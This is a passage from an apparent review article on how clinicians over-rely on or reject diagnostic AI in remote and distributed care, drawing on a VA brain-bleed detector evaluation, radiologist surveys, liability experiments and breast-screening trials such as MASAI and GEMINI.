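After adjustment, visible suggestions raised the rate of shared mistakes by 17.0 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a decrease of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8, so the result is consistent with either no over-reliance or a large amount.

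In the published counts, doctors' first diagnoses matched a correct suggestion in 47 of 73 consultations when it was hidden (64%) and in 73 of 89 when it was visible (82%). On these unadjusted figures, seeing a suggestion raised agreement by 16 to 18 percentage points whether the suggestion was right or wrong. We would expect this if the doctors gave the assistant some weight but could not tell when it was mistaken, like the radiologist in the arithmetic above.

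*A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the version the researchers submitted in June 2026, reported that doctors had 1.94 times the odds of adopting a wrong suggestion when they could see it (confidence interval 1.11 to 3.41), and called this a measurable sign of automation bias. The published version is less definite. Its odds ratio is 2.08, but the confidence interval, 0.89 to 5.19, includes 1, and the researchers describe only possible over-reliance. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The researchers have published their data and code.

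### What distance could add

Distance might make each of these mistakes more likely, but the experiments above did not test this directly. Some of Qazi and colleagues' physicians took part by video, but the researchers randomised the advice rather than the physicians' location. The doctors in Madrid all worked remotely, so the study had no in-clinic group to compare them with.

**Time pressure** may lead clinicians to accept wrong AI diagnoses, but this has only been partly tested, and its link with distance is inferred. A teleradiologist with a queue from dozens of hospitals may have little time to question a flag. In Madrid, Cusacovich and colleagues tested whether the assistant's effect on diagnostic accuracy changed with the number of consultations a doctor had completed in the previous two hours. The assistant appeared to help less after a busy spell, but the result was not statistically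 significant. Because the analysis measured overall accuracy, it does not establish whether busy doctors accepted more wrong suggestions. Remote doctors are also not always more rushed, since a remote specialist with a short list may have more time than an emergency doctor with a full waiting room.

**Difficult verification (some evidence, but its link with distance is inferred).** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to automation more when its output is harder to check. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this could explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnostic argument takes almost as much work as making the diagnosis.

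Even a simple check of an AI diagnosis could take more effort at a distance. A remote radiologist may have to request an old scan from another hospital's archive, and a virtual urgent care doctor may have to send the patient somewhere for a test. Even clinicians who have the evidence may not recognize that the AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The outcomes showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this from them. Remote clinicians often receive no such feedback.

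**No physical examination (inferred).** Clinicians who can't examine the patient might accept a wrong AI diagnosis because they miss a change that only the doctor at the bedside can see. Doctors in the Madrid simulation could ask for examination findings whether or not they saw the AI's suggestions, so the study does not show what happens when those findings are unavailable. The missing examination might also make some clinicians more cautious, leading them to order a test or send the patient to be seen in person.

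**There may be no colleague to ask (inferred).** A clinician who doubts an AI result can often ask someone nearby in a hospital, but may have nobody to ask on a night shift at home. The doctors in Madrid worked alone under both conditions, so their results cannot show how many mistakes a conversation would have prevented. A colleague could offer new evidence if they had just examined the patient, but might have little to add if they had seen only the same AI overlay.

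## Why do clinicians reject AI findings, including correct ones?

Clinicians who work with an AI tool every day see how often it is wrong. When a disease is rare, most of the tool's positive findings can be wrong even if the tool is fairly accurate. Clinicians then have good reason to doubt its findings, and will probably reject some correct ones. The most detailed evidence comes from live distributed care in the teleradiology programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where staff measured the accuracy of a brain-bleed detector and later surveyed radiologists who had access to it.

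### A brain-bleed detector in a national teleradiology programme

In *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) evaluated CINA, a bleed detector from Avicenna.ai, on 61,704 consecutive scans from January 2023 to February 2024. The programme's radiologists read urgent head CTs remotely, and CINA gave them an overlay marking any suspected bleed. The detector returned an error on 3,383 scans (5.5%), which the accuracy figures exclude.

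Radiologists reported a bleed in 2.7% of the remaining scans. The detector flagged 75.6% of the scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and left 92.1% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Only 21.1% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). Some false alarms came from image artefacts, calcifications, strokes without bleeding or the after-effects of surgery, and others had no clear cause.

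The false alarms also seem to have slowed reading. Scans without a bleed took about a minute longer to read, on average, when the detector had flagged them than when it had not. Unflagged scans without a bleed were no quicker to read than similar scans before the detector was in use. The flag may not account for the whole minute, because a scan with artefacts or old surgery is probably slower to read anyway.

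The evaluation could not measure how often radiologists rejected a correct flag, because it treated their reports as the right answer. If a radiologist dismissed a real bleed that the detector had flagged, the evaluation counted the scan as a false alarm. The published rates imply about 4,500 false alarms. If 1% of those were real bleeds, radiologists would have rejected a correct flag for about 45 patients, and the detector's true sensitivity would still be within one percentage point of the published figure. To find such cases, other radiologists would have to reread a sample of the flagged scans without seeing the original reports, or researchers would have to check whether a bleed was found later.

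### Why four flags in five were false

At the VA's rates, 10,000 scans would include 270 with a bleed, of which the detector would flag 204 and miss 66. It would also wrongly flag 7.9% of the 9,730 scans without a bleed, or about 769. Radiologists would therefore see 973 flags, of which only 204, or about one in five, would be right. Most flags would be wrong because there are 36 times as many scans without a bleed as with one, so even a small error rate produces many false flags.

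Now suppose that 20% of the scans show a bleed, and that the detector is exactly as sensitive and specific as before:

| Per 10,000 scans | 2.7% have a bleed | 20% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 270 | 2,000 |
| Bleeds flagged | 204 | 1,512 |
| Bleeds missed | 66 | 488 |
| False alarms | 769 | 632 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21.0% | 70.5% |
| Share of unflagged scans with a bleed | 0.7% | 6.2% |

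The same software is now right on about 70% of its flags. Radiologists at the two hospitals could hold opposite opinions of it and both be correct about their own patients. The calculation also helps explain why 58.2% of flags were right in the Medica audit. About 8.5% of scans in that audit showed a bleed, and at that rate the VA's detector would have been right on about 47% of its flags. Most of the gap between the two services therefore comes from how common bleeds were rather than from the software.

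An unflagged scan is less reassuring where bleeds are more common. At the VA's rate, fewer than one in 100 unflagged scans contains a bleed, compared with about one in 16 when 20% of patients have one. A radiologist who moves from the VA's rate to the higher one should trust flags more and unflagged scans less.

The 20% column could also describe a group of patients within one hospital. The woman in the earlier example was confused after a fall and was taking blood thinners, so her chance of a bleed was presumably well above 2.7%. A flag on her scan therefore deserves more trust than a flag on the average scan. The emergency doctor learned these details about her at the bedside, but the remote radiologist knows them only if the referral mentions them.

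Real hospitals will not match either column exactly, because sensitivity and specificity also vary. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* found that the AI system it tested was more sensitive in patients with neurological symptoms, more specific in patients with injuries, and somewhat less accurate during night shifts.

### Doubting a flag and ignoring it

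At the VA, 21.0% of flagged scans contain a bleed, so a radiologist who assumed that every flag was false would be right about four times out of five. Ignoring the marked areas would still be a mistake, because a flagged scan is almost 30 times as likely to contain a bleed as an unflagged one (0.7%). About a tenth of the scans are flagged, and they contain about three-quarters of the bleeds.

The detector matters most when it contradicts her own reading. Suppose, using invented figures, that without the detector she finds 95% of bleeds and correctly clears 99% of scans without one, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. She would miss about ten of the 204 bleeds that the detector flags, and correctly read about 761 of its 769 false alarms as clear. The detector would therefore flag about 771 scans that she had read as clear, and it would be right on about ten of them, or 1.3%.

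She has good reason to doubt a flag that contradicts her, but those ten scans are nearly all the help the detector can give her in finding bleeds. On her own she would miss 13 or 14 of the 270 bleeds, and the detector flags ten of those. To catch them, she would have to take a second look at about 77 scans for each bleed she found. At a minute per scan, that would be an hour and a quarter of extra work per bleed, which many patients would consider worthwhile. If 20% of the scans showed a bleed, she would need only about nine second looks for each one she found.

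Her mistakes and the detector's are probably related in practice, since a tiny bleed is hard for both to detect. The flags would then catch fewer of the bleeds she misses, and each one caught would take more extra work.

Ignoring flags can also lengthen waits where the software reorders the queue. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, a study of another bleed detector, linked it to significantly shorter waits before radiologists opened inpatient and outpatient scans. Emergency scans showed only a trend in that direction. Any such benefit depends on radiologists opening flagged scans early, even though they expect most flags to be false.

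### What the radiologists thought of the detector

Del Gaizo's 2026 survey suggests that VA radiologists were very cautious about the detector. Sixty-five of them answered 15 questions anonymously, including 23 neuroradiologists, who specialise in imaging of the brain and nervous system.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my own interpretation | 50.8% |
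| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my initial impression | 3.1% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| The time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |

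Only two radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a conflicting flag is right about once in 77 times. However, more than a third thought the AI made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed. The two answers are compatible if radiologists treat a flag as a reason to look again and then trust their own reading.

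Some respondents judged the detector more harshly than its evaluation justified. Fewer than a third agreed that it identifies most bleeds, although it had flagged 75.6% of the bleeds that radiologists reported. Del Gaizo links this to what other researchers call an accuracy paradox, in which a technically accurate system seems inaccurate to its users because most of its alerts are false. Radiologists also notice every false alarm they have to check but learn nothing new from a correct flag on an obvious bleed, and several respondents commented that the detector mainly found obvious bleeds. Seeing the software make one memorable mistake may also lower trust.

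Neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to say that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits (12 of 23, compared with 10 of 42). Specialists may have less to gain from the detector, but the groups are small, and Del Gaizo treats the difference as a question for further research.

False alarms can make radiologists doubt their own judgment as well as teach them to ignore the software. Almost a third (30.8%) said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few described unnecessary consultations. A false alarm can therefore leave a radiologist less sure of a correct reading even if she rejects the flag.

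The 6.2% who admitted looking less thoroughly after a negative result were only four people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 14.8%. Self-reporting is a bigger problem, because radiologists may not want to admit a lapse, even anonymously, and may not notice it. In the British eye-tracking study described earlier, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used its prompts than when they read without them. To learn whether the VA radiologists became less careful, researchers would need to record how long the radiologists looked at each scan, or have others check the scans for missed bleeds.

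Each percentage counts only people who agreed or strongly agreed, so the other 96.9% on the conflict question include some who were neutral. Radiologists with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were also judging version 1.0 of one product in one organisation, and might well have put more trust in a detector with fewer false alarms.

### Flags that arrive too late

Clinicians sometimes appear to have rejected an AI finding that they had not seen in time. Seven of the 65 respondents commented that the AI output was sometimes late or missing when they were reading the scan. If a radiologist signs her report before the flag appears, a later comparison of the two will show a disagreement, even though she had no chance to consider the finding. Researchers who count overrides need to know when the output reached the radiologist, just as the researchers at Cedars-Sinai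 needed to know whether physicians had scrolled down.

A late flag also creates work that an early one would not. The radiologist has moved on to another patient, perhaps at another hospital, and must reopen the first scan to check the flag. If the emergency doctor can also see the flag, he may already be acting on a report that the AI now contradicts, and someone has to call to resolve the discrepancy. Del Gaizo suggests that heavy caseloads, pressure for fast reports and communication between separate sites could make false alarms especially disruptive in teleradiology. The survey did not compare teleradiologists with radiologists who work in hospitals, so this is an inference.

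Some respondents worried about the legal consequences of when AI flags appear. If a patient sues over a bleed that the radiologist missed, an AI flag could look like a warning she ignored, even if it appeared after she signed the report. One radiologist wrote that the AI "could potentially 'frame' me."

### Blame for overriding the AI

About a third of the VA radiologists (32.3%) said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of studies in another specialty, similarly estimated that 38% of clinicians worried about accountability for misdiagnosis, although the individual studies ranged from 12% to 85%. These findings don't establish that fear of a lawsuit changed anyone's diagnosis. If it does have an effect, it should make radiologists more likely to accept flags they would otherwise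 reject.

Radiologists had reason to worry about juries long before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out, because by then even the jurors can see it. The review connects this with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. An AI overlay could make the problem worse, since the patient's lawyer can show that the software flagged the abnormality at the time.

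In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had missed something an AI had flagged than if there had been no AI. The study also suggested that jurors might be more lenient if they knew how often the AI's flags were false. A radiologist at the VA, where four out of five flags were false, could tell jurors that rate.

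An experiment on treatment decisions found a similar but milder pattern. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a fictional malpractice case. A doctor chose a chemotherapy dose that harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

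The average ratings from the US adults are easiest to interpret when they are arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In each row, the doctors gave the same treatment and the patient suffered the same harm. In both, the US adults rated the decision 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care got the lowest rating, and neither that advice nor normal practice supported her decision. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reported the same pattern as these US results in an earlier experiment, which used the same scenario and recruited 2,000 people in March 2020.

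German physicians stood in for the independent medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. They too judged the nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but its recommendation made no clear difference to how they judged the standard dose. Among the German public, the AI's recommendation made a clear difference only for the standard dose.

A doctor who follows the AI may therefore get some legal protection, at least with jurors. The effect is modest, since even the lowest US rating is above the midpoint of the scale. Participants also rated the decision on their own, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors. A radiologist's case would also differ because there is usually a right answer about whether a bleed was visible, whereas two doctors can reasonably choose different doses.

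### Blame for following it

Clinicians can also expect blame if they follow the AI and it turns out to be wrong. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Medical Protection, a British organisation that protects doctors and other health professionals, which warns that clinicians who follow bad advice may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim even though they had little control over the software. It says patients may also accuse clinicians of negligence if they reject advice that proves appropriate. Medical Protection adds that product liability law in England and Wales does not cover standalone software, though Phillips notes that the law is not entirely settled.

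The two pressures do not necessarily cancel out. A radiologist who fears blame either way might write that she cannot exclude a bleed, or recommend a repeat scan. This partly protects her, but the emergency doctor then has to decide about the blood thinners and the transfer with a less useful report. The VA survey did not cover such hedging, so how often it happens is unknown.

Fear of liability may also discourage doctors from using AI in the first place. The American Medical Association (AMA) says that liability concerns make US physicians hesitate to adopt it. In the survey behind the AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions physicians considered essential for building trust. The same survey found that 81% of physicians already used AI at work, most commonly to summarise research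 and write clinical documentation, so these concerns have hardly stopped them from using it for lower-risk tasks.

### Who should answer for a wrong flag?

In late October 2026 the AMA published a brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the software, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The association does not think doctors should be expected to protect patients from AI errors when they have no say in much of how the software is developed and deployed. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs.

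The AMA went further on 9 November, when its House of Delegates adopted a new policy. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will campaign for laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Although the policy doesn't itself change the law, the AMA is an organisation of physicians and its proposals would move liability away from them.

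More generally, the AMA's framework for AI agents in clinical care, released on 13 October, bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The VA's detector gives some idea of how this might work for a distributed team. The developer designs the detector and should know what triggers its false alarms. The teleradiology programme can control which radiologists see the output and whether it arrives in time. The radiologist controls how carefully she checks the marked area.

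On that basis, a radiologist who signed her report before the flag appeared would bear little responsibility for ignoring it. A radiologist who saw the flag, examined the area and reasonably concluded that it was a calcification would have a good defence even if she was wrong. A radiologist who had stopped looking at flags would not have that defence. A law that protects physicians who reject AI advice would need to distinguish between the last two cases to avoid protecting radiologists who dismiss flags unread.

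## Do two clinicians who see the same AI output still check each other?

Two clinicians can still check each other, but they will catch fewer errors if the same wrong output has influenced them both. A second opinion is most useful when the second clinician has other evidence, or at least reaches a conclusion before learning the first one's. The argument that a shared AI output makes second opinions less effective rests mainly on arithmetic and on experiments outside medicine. The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening, and it is more encouraging than the arithmetic.

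### Why agreement can mislead

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives the usual explanation of why several people often judge better than one. Each person's judgement combines some real information with random error, and the random errors tend to cancel out. But people who follow the same news or share biases also make some of the same errors. These do not cancel, so people agree more often without being more accurate.

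If the AI had missed the bleed in the earlier head CT example, the lack of a flag might have led the radiologist to report a normal scan. Rereading her report would have given the emergency doctor no reason to doubt it. His examination of the patient would still have been an independent check, since neither the AI nor the radiologist had any part in it.

### The chance that both readers miss the disease

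Suppose that two readers look at the same scans with the same AI output. Let m be the share of diseased cases in which the AI is wrong. Each reader misses the disease with probability a when the AI is right and probability b when it is wrong. Overall, one reader misses this share of diseased cases:

(1 − m)a + mb

For both readers to miss, we multiply their probabilities separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong:

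(1 − m)a² + mb²

In a hypothetical example, the AI is wrong on 20% of diseased cases (m = 0.2). Each reader misses 5% of the diseased cases the AI gets right (a = 0.05) and 50% of those it gets wrong (b = 0.5).

| Per 1,000 patients with the disease | AI finds it | AI misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| One reader misses | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Both readers miss | 2 | 50 | 52 |

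With the AI, each reader misses 14% of diseased cases, and both readers miss 5.2% of them. Without AI, two independent readers who each missed 15% would both miss only 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15). The AI therefore makes each reader slightly less likely to miss the disease but more than doubles the chance that both miss it. A hospital that tested the AI on one reader at a time would not detect this increase in shared misses.

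A second reader who sees the same AI output catches fewer of the first reader's misses because the AI also missed most of those cases (100 of 140, or 71%). She misses 52 of the 140 (37%), whereas an independent reader without AI would miss 15%.

If the two readers' misses were unrelated, both would miss 1.96% of cases (0.14 × 0.14). The remaining 3.24 percentage points come from their shared exposure to the AI and equal m(1 − m)(b − a)². This term is zero if readers are equally likely to miss the disease whether the AI is right or wrong, and small if the AI is rarely wrong. With the same invented a and b, both readers would miss fewer than 2.25% of cases only if the AI missed fewer than about 8% of diseased cases. The brain-bleed detectors at Medica and the VA missed 14.3% and 24.4% of bleeds.

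Sharing an AI output is not necessarily harmful in itself. If readers missed only 15% of cases when the AI was wrong, the same rate as without it, both would miss only 0.65% of all cases. The result therefore depends heavily on the invented 50% miss rate. That rate is plausible, since readers in the British eye-tracking study typically missed more than half of the cancers the AI had missed, although some of those cancers were hard to see even without its prompts.

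The formula assumes that both readers are equally skilled and equally influenced by the AI, that neither sees the other's answer, and that their misses are independent among the cases the AI missed. In a distributed team, the second clinician often reads the first one's report. If this raises her miss rate from 50% to 80% when the AI and the first reader have both missed the disease, the share of cases that both clinicians miss rises from 5.2% to 8.2%.

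### Readers without AI also make the same mistakes

The 2.25% figure for unaided readers is too low because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of diseased cases are hard, and that each reader misses 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Each reader still misses 15% overall, but they now both miss the same 4.5% of diseased cases, only slightly below the 5.2% with AI. Differences in difficulty would probably raise the AI figure too, so this correction alone doesn't show which pair is safer.

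*Tool and Trainer* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, shows how much shared mistakes can reduce the benefit of combining opinions. Participants without AI were right 77.8% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority answer of any three would have been right 87.4% of the time. It was right only 82.1% of the time, so combining three opinions gave less than half the expected improvement.

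Participants in another group had AI help with the first 15 cases and then diagnosed the next 15 without it. On those later cases they made fewer shared errors than the group without AI, and their majority answers came closer to what would be expected if their errors were independent (93.2%, against 95.8%). Practising with AI therefore does not necessarily lead people to make the same errors. But this result concerns what participants learned from the AI, not what happens while two people look at the same output.

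How much an AI adds to clinicians' shared mistakes also depends on whether it misses the same cases they do. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a breast-screening AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. The AI was evidently much better at finding cancers that people had also found.

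The gap exaggerates how much the AI repeats human mistakes, because many interval cancers were not clearly visible at screening. In earlier studies, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The 44.5% is also encouraging, because it means the AI gave its top score to many women whom screening had cleared. An AI with partly different weaknesses could catch errors that a second person would miss, which is the main reason for trying it in double reading.

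### An AI that decides who gets a second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the strongest evidence that AI need not weaken double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In the study Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start, but looked at the images before switching on the AI's marks.

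The researchers wanted the AI to influence the radiologists' judgement. They planned "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" by making radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall those with high scores.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a 29% higher detection rate. They recalled 2.1% of women with AI and 1.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With AI, they did 44.2% fewer readings because most mammograms needed only one reader.

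If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many more cancers, some of those cancers should have appeared later as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, below the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

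These rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the extra detections. Some of these extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

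The MASAI trial mostly compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists, because only 7.2% of the women in the AI group had mammograms with a score of 10. It therefore doesn't directly test whether two readers who see the same AI output check each other. The two radiologists in the comparison group were not fully independent, because the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. By contrast, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* says that the German programme requires two independent radiologists.

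The trial's procedure is also vulnerable when the AI gives a cancer a low score, because the score may reassure the first radiologist and means that no second radiologist reads the scan. In the interim results, radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A radiologist who almost never finds anything in this group could easily become less careful. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if people come to see the AI as safe.

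The radiologists often overruled the AI when it gave a high score. The researchers had told them to recall every woman the AI put in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. This figure doesn't show how carefully they looked when the AI found nothing.

### An AI that readers see only after deciding

A breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, used AI while keeping its readers independent. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women in 2023. Two people read each woman's mammograms, and a third settled any disagreement. None of them could see the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammograms again with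 the AI's marks visible.

The senior readers reviewed images from 1,345 women and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by 10.4%. The senior readers dismissed 96% of the AI's suggestions, most of them within 30 seconds. They made more than half of the dismissals after comparing the images with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

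GEMINI also roughly indicates how often two readers without AI miss the same cancer. In four of the 11 extra cases, a third reader had already considered the mammogram and decided against recall. In the other seven, or 6% of the 117 cancers found, both original readers had missed the cancer. If their misses were independent, each reader would have to miss about a quarter of the cancers for both to miss 6%. Either the Aberdeen readers missed that many individually, or they tended to miss the same ones. The true figure is probably higher than 6%, because the researchers do not yet have three years of follow-up on interval cancers.

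On its own, the extra review added 6% to the workload and raised recalls by 11.3%. To save work, de Vries and colleagues combined it with a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recall. This was the study's main workflow:

| Compared with double reading | MASAI | GEMINI, extra review | GEMINI, main workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
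| Type of evidence | Randomised trial | Live use | Partly simulated |
| Did the original readers see the AI's opinion first? | Yes | No | No |
| Cancers detected | 29% more | 10.4% more | 10.4% more |
| Women recalled | 8% more, possibly by chance | 11.3% more | 0.8% fewer |
| Readings | 44.2% fewer | 6% more | Up to 31% fewer |

The 31% saving assumes that one senior reader does each extra review, and it falls to 19% with three. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew the AI was often the only other check. Some of the study's authors worked for the AI's vendor or another AI company, although the main analysis took place in a workspace the vendor could not access.

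Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also kept the AI's results from the radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in that study, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%).

These studies show that AI can take over part of a second reader's work without an obvious loss of safety. They cannot establish whether showing readers the AI's output is better than hiding it, because they used different software, populations and procedures. To test this, MASAI would have needed a third group of women whose radiologists decided before seeing the AI score.

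These findings also apply only partly to distributed teams. MASAI recruited women at four sites, but all the radiologists worked in one unit and could refer difficult cases to a joint meeting. In both MASAI and GEMINI, the second reader was qualified to interpret the same images as the first. An emergency doctor who receives a head CT report overnight usually cannot reread the scan to a radiologist's standard and has no joint meeting to attend.

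### Diagnoses that travel in reports and referrals

An AI diagnosis can keep influencing clinicians long after anyone last looked at the software. Suppose the AI in a virtual urgent care clinic wrongly suggests sinusitis, and the physician accepts this and enters it in the patient's record. A week later, another clinician sees the entry and prescribes a second antibiotic for "persistent sinusitis". A third then refers the patient to a specialist with "recurrent sinusitis".

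The specialist now sees the same diagnosis from three clinicians, which makes it look well supported, but if nobody has examined the patient or ordered a test, it is still the AI's original suggestion. The diagnosis is also worded more confidently now, since "recurrent" implies that earlier episodes were confirmed. New evidence, such as a nasal examination or a scan, could stop clinicians from repeating the diagnosis unchecked. The failure of the first antibiotic was already a clue that the diagnosis might be wrong, but the second clinician explained it away.

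*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives some reason to think that apparent agreement would influence the specialist. In its experiments, people answered non-medical questions, saw the opinions of several AI advisers and then gave a final answer. Participants were more likely to replace a wrong first answer with correct advice when all three advisers agreed than when they were divided. With five advisers, one dissenting adviser partly relieved the pressure to conform. However, disagreement did not reliably make final answers more accurate.

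Those participants at least knew they were looking at several AI opinions. The specialist cannot tell from the referral that its three apparent opinions have one source. Marking the original entry as AI-assisted might help her trace that source, but the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues suggests that a label alone would not protect her much from bad advice. Wrong advice misled physicians in that experiment whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. She would learn more from a record of what each clinician had checked.

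### Teams that consult one AI together

Clinicians who discuss a case by phone or video might correct each other's mistakes, but an AI can also influence what they discuss. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on this influence outside medicine. In one, participants used ChatGPT to answer customer complaints and then discussed the task with another person. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to be either empathetic or formal, to see whether its style would affect the later conversation. In the other experiment, teams of three or four people solved a problem together with a voice assistant.

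Riedl and colleagues report that an AI influenced the words people used with one another, the topics they paid attention to and their shared understanding of the task. These effects could appear when the AI was gone, when it was not very capable and when people said they had little trust in it. If the same is true of clinicians, a team could doubt an AI diagnosis and still spend most of its conversation on it.

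In a stroke network, for instance, the local doctor and the distant specialist might both receive an alert about a blocked artery and spend their few minutes on the phone discussing it. This would be efficient if the alert was right, but if it was wrong, neither might mention the low blood sugar causing the patient's symptoms. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because they measured communication and cohesion rather than whether teams caught the AI's mistakes.

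### When the AI result stays on file

Some of the VA radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. Clinicians who feel this way may agree with an AI because they expect someone to compare their decision with its output later. Two radiologists who feel this pressure may report the same finding even though each privately doubts it, and readers of their reports may take the agreement as reassurance.

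In a pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists thought the AI results would be kept. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI results on the first occasion and saw sham results on the other three. The researchers had made the sham results wrong for 12 patients, with eight false alarms and four misses. In one condition, they told the radiologists that the AI results would not be saved.

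The comparison is useful because the X-rays and the planted errors stay the same while the radiologists' expectations change. But six radiologists and four planted misses give only 24 relevant readings on each occasion, so the pilot could detect only a large effect on missed disease. Since all six read the same X-rays, the data could also show how often two radiologists made the same mistake in each condition, which is what matters for a second opinion.

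## What does an AI error seen by one team tell another?

A second team can learn from an AI error only if they hear about it and the tool is likely to fail in the same way at their site. Clinicians often take their opinion of a tool from colleagues or their hospital, but many errors go unnoticed by anyone who could pass them on. The same product can also perform quite differently in two hospitals, so an error at one may not recur at the other. Researchers have studied how opinions spread mostly through experiments and interviews with individuals, and whether errors recur through accuracy studies on real scans.

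### Seeing an error at first hand

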